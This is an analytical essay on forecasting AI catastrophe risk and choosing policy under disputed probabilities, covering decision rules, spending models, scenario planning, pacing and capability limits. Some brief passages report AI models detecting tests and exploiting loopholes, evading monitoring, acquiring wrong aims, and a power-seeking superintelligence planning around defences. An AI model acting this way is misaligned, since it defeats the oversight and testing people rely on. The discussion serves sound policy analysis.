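Superforecasters earn their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and researchers have found that they stay accurate on them for several years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) warns that this track record makes them an imperfect fit for long-term questions. AI forecasters have a similar problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions per season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Forecasters can look up earlier elections and polls, and they learn the result within months.

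People with a good record of forecasting AI earned it on questions other than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that they succeeded largely by extending trends in capability, even when the results sounded like science fiction. One of the best-known examples is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its predictions about politics, international relations and culture mostly didn't. Whether powerful AI causes a catastrophe depends a great deal on how governments, companies and voters react to it, and predictions about such reactions are the weakest part of this record.

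Alexander's November 2026 list of untested steps concerns how far the AI forecasters' skill extends. AI progress itself is one of the hard cases. He writes that methods that work in other fields seem to fail there, and that top forecasters have underestimated progress every year, though some experts he consulted disagree that there is a problem.

Conditional forecasting means estimating what would follow if something else happened. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models were significantly worse at this than at ordinary forecasting. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. This weakness matters for the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which uses models to estimate how the danger would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a capability score to which it had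 given only a 25 percent chance of being exceeded within six months, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. An increase is plausible, but nobody has shown that the models are good at estimating its size.

Even a perfect conditional forecast might not answer a policymaker's question, because it doesn't separate causation from correlation. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and strict limits on AI would halve the risk of catastrophe in either case, from 20 to 10 percent in a dangerous world and from 2 to 1 percent in a safe one. If governments impose limits in 90 percent of dangerous worlds and 10 percent of safe ones, the risk is 9.1 percent in worlds with limits and 3.8 percent in worlds without them. A forecaster who reported both numbers accurately would make a helpful policy look harmful. The expert panel's figures for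 slow and rapid progress have the same problem. Rapid progress might be more common in worlds where companies are reckless, so slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth.

Alexander reports that one company tries to get around this by having AI models forecast many combinations of circumstances, then comparing cases that differ in only one respect. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see what that decision caused. This is a sensible way to test whether AI models can tell causes from coincidences. But the rules of *Freeciv* stay the same from game to game, while a forecaster estimating the risk from superintelligence also has to guess the rules.

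## How to decide when the probability is in dispute

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI even if forecasters never agree on a probability. They can start by working out the probability at which the best choice changes, then check whether the disputed estimates fall on both sides of it. The $1 billion programme in the earlier example was worth its price if the chance of extinction was above about one in 8 million. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance of existential catastrophe about 10,000 times higher than that. If they and the worried group both think such a programme would work, both should fund it despite their dispute over the probability. More expensive measures are harder to agree on.

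### One decision under four rules

Suppose a government can hold back more powerful AI for a month or a year while researchers test the latest systems. All the numbers here are invented. Delay makes new medicines arrive later, which leads to half a million deaths if it lasts a month and 6 million if it lasts a year. A month of testing removes 4 percent of the risk that AI kills everyone, and a year removes 10 percent, because testers find the most obvious faults first. If the risk is 1 percent, a year's delay lowers it to 0.9 percent. That saves 8 million lives on average, 2 million more than are lost by waiting for medicines.

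| Choice | Net lives saved if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One month | −0.18 million | +2.7 million | +31.5 million |
| One year | −5.2 million | +2 million | +74 million |

The simplest rule is to take your best guess of the risk and choose the option with the highest expected value. The best option differs in each column: no delay at 0.1 percent, a month at 1 percent and a year at 10 percent. It changes at risks of about 0.16 and 1.1 percent, both well within the range of published estimates.

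A best guess ignores the other probabilities that the forecaster thinks are possible. Officials can instead average over the range, weighting each probability by how likely they think it is. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.1 percent, but give a 9 percent chance that it is 1 percent and a 1 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The average is 0.28 percent, so they should delay for a month, even though not delaying is best at 0.1 percent, by far the most likely figure in their view. If they think the three figures are equally likely, the average is 3.7 percent and they should delay for a year. Averaging may not settle a dispute about the probability, because people can also disagree about the weights.

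Cautious officials may prefer to avoid the worst case, but comparing the worst possible outcome of each choice doesn't help, because everyone could die under all three. A more useful rule is to assume the highest probability in the range and choose the option with the best expected value, which is a year's delay. But then whoever sets the top of the range makes the decision. If officials include Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent, they should accept any one-year delay that causes fewer than about 800 million deaths. The same rule can also rule out a delay if it might let a careless rival take the lead and raise the risk.

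The last approach is to choose a policy with acceptable results at every probability, even if it is rarely the best. The government might require that its policy never cause a net loss of more than a million lives, and that it save at least 20 million if the risk turns out to be 10 percent. Only the month's delay meets both requirements. If the government instead accepted a net loss of up to 6 million lives but required at least 50 million saved at 10 percent, only the year's delay would qualify.

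| Rule | Choice | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a best guess | No delay, a month or a year | The guess |
| Expected value over a range | A month or a year | The weights |
| Avoiding the worst case | A year | The highest probability allowed |
| Acceptable at every probability | A month | The standards for "acceptable" |

Each of these rules requires different judgements, some of which are easier to agree on than others. A parliament can debate how many deaths to accept from a precaution, but it can't usefully vote on whether the risk is 0.1 or 10 percent.

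### How much to spend

Charles Jones, whose equation for research the growth models adapt, applies expected value to AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, this comes to $5,000 per person a year. Jones concludes that spending 5 percent of GDP every year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

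Jones compares this with Covid. By his estimate, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. In most scenarios of his more detailed model, a country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if it gives future generations no weight.

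The investment newsletter post *preventing the terminator scenario* reports that the best level of spending in the main case is about four times the US defence budget. The best level is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk over the next ten years is half as large, 5.9 percent if spending removes only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if future generations count.

The sums are large because policymakers value lives so highly, and they stay substantial under much more sceptical assumptions. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent over twenty years and the spending removes a tenth of it. Jones's simple calculation then justifies spending $50 per person per year, or about $17 billion a year for the United States. That would fund a great deal of research, though it would not justify closing down an industry.

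The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk, because nobody has data on how past spending on AI risk affected the chance of extinction. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, pointed to "huge uncertainty" about the model's inputs, but praised Jones for working on an important problem despite the lack of data. According to DT Next, an Indian newspaper, Jones himself wrote that the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". His probabilities also come from the kind of forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore.

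The comparison with Covid supports Jones less than it seems to. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk is worth $30,000 per person, but 4 percent of GDP was only about $2,600 per person in 2020. Americans gave up less than a tenth of what the formula would justify. Perhaps they should have given up more, or perhaps the formula overstates what people will pay. Economists get the $10 million from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. People may not pay at the same rate when the bill is more than a year's income.

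The cost-benefit calculation doesn't need infinite or astronomical stakes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this is an advantage for governments, because an argument from the far future would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't impose. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes without requiring such sacrifices.

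Pausing deployment to work on safety is another option besides spending. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds this option to an earlier model by Jones of how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth from AI. The post also allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. In the extended model, this weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who will get richer anyway have less to gain from it.

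### Scenarios without probabilities

The British government has adopted something close to the fourth rule. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures against which officials can test their plans, but gives no probabilities for them.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Little disruption, and security measures contain most harms |
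| Open Frontier | The same | Many people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | The economy booms, and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Job losses are widespread, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at almost all mental tasks | AI systems with the wrong aims pose severe risks, and competitors neglect safety |

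The method begins with the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. For the first edition, researchers chose five factors and described two extremes for each, giving 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five most varied and informative. The new edition uses six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

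A department might plan to train AI inspectors by 2029. That plan might work well in Slow Burn but come too late in Take-Off. Officials who notice this could also arrange to borrow experts from universities in an emergency, which would cost little if the emergency never came. They could see that the original plan was fragile without agreeing on the chance of Take-Off.

But they would have to form some view of how likely Take-Off is before spending a lot of money. Treating all five scenarios as equally important amounts to giving Take-Off a 20 percent chance, and ignoring it amounts to giving it none. METR's study of Anthropic, despite its wide margins of error, is evidence about whether something like Take-Off has begun, so the Government Office for Science goes too far when it states that data and calculation cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind.

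The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the problem of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may get stuck with rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. According to the report, AI progress could plausibly slow, continue as before or accelerate dramatically by 2030, perhaps accelerating because AI speeds up AI research. The report makes no policy recommendations.

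Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Testing for malfunctions has become harder because AI models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release, which makes waiting for evidence riskier.

The report highlights "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises in advance to apply particular safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Nobody has to agree on how likely the ability is, but the company needs a test that will detect it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and most such plans are still voluntary.

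### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. This is a good reason to ask for probabilities that depend on policy, as Yudkowsky does, but we still need to estimate how much each policy would help.

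*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the laws Amodei wants for companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Governments or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block training and release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels unless safety had kept up.

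The proposal most relevant to an intelligence explosion is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time. With a 60-day wait, there could be at most six successive generations in a year, however quickly AI does research. This would rule out a mathematical singularity, but progress could still be very fast.

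Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's simulation. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

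This result comes from a single simulation. Besides postponing superintelligence, a wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it influences the next one, and to let them use the model for safety and security work in the meantime.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. But the six-week delay is a real sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

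Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's measures fall far short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume at the slowest pace that kept the United States ahead.

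Their dispute is mostly about how much a given delay would reduce the danger. In the invented example, a year's delay removed 10 percent of the risk. If it removed only 1 percent, the delay would be barely worthwhile if the risk were 10 percent, and a serious mistake if the risk were 1 percent. Researchers have collected hundreds of estimates of p(doom), but far fewer of how much a delay would reduce it.

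### A limit on capability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. As Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman focus on how much smarter than people it should be allowed to get.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. Taken alone, that is a rule for avoiding the worst case, but in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They reconcile the two with limits on AI's intelligence that rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were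 good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not specify the first limit, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

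In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity has serious faults as a measure. He pointed out that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and get feedback on the results.

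*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports his examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would have stopped the weaker model first.

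Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by adjusting their training so that a model's perplexity looked worse without making the model less capable. Honest companies might respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models the wrong aims. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

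He would add three measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. If the limit had been a doubling, the regulator's choice of method would have determined whether Anthropic had broken it.

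### Resilience

Delays and limits are meant to make a disaster less likely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on society's ability to withstand one. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

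Building resilience is useful when the probability is in dispute because it protects against many dangers at once. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for a faulty software update, or for an attack by criminals or an AI system. A country that can make vaccines quickly benefits whether the next virus comes from a laboratory or an animal. Such measures can be worth their cost even if the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible, so sceptics and worried people can support them for different reasons.

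An irreversible catastrophe is a much harder case, because humanity can't recover if it is extinct or no longer controls its own institutions. Unlike a virus, a superintelligence that sought power could also study people's defences and plan around them.

Resilience can still lower the risk of extinction if the catastrophe builds up from smaller ones. In Carlsmith's fifth step, $1 trillion of damage grows into a permanent loss of human power. If better defences cut the probability of that step from 40 to 30 percent, his estimate of the total risk would fall from 5.1 to 3.9 percent. An intelligence explosion would reduce this benefit, because people would have less time to repair their defences.
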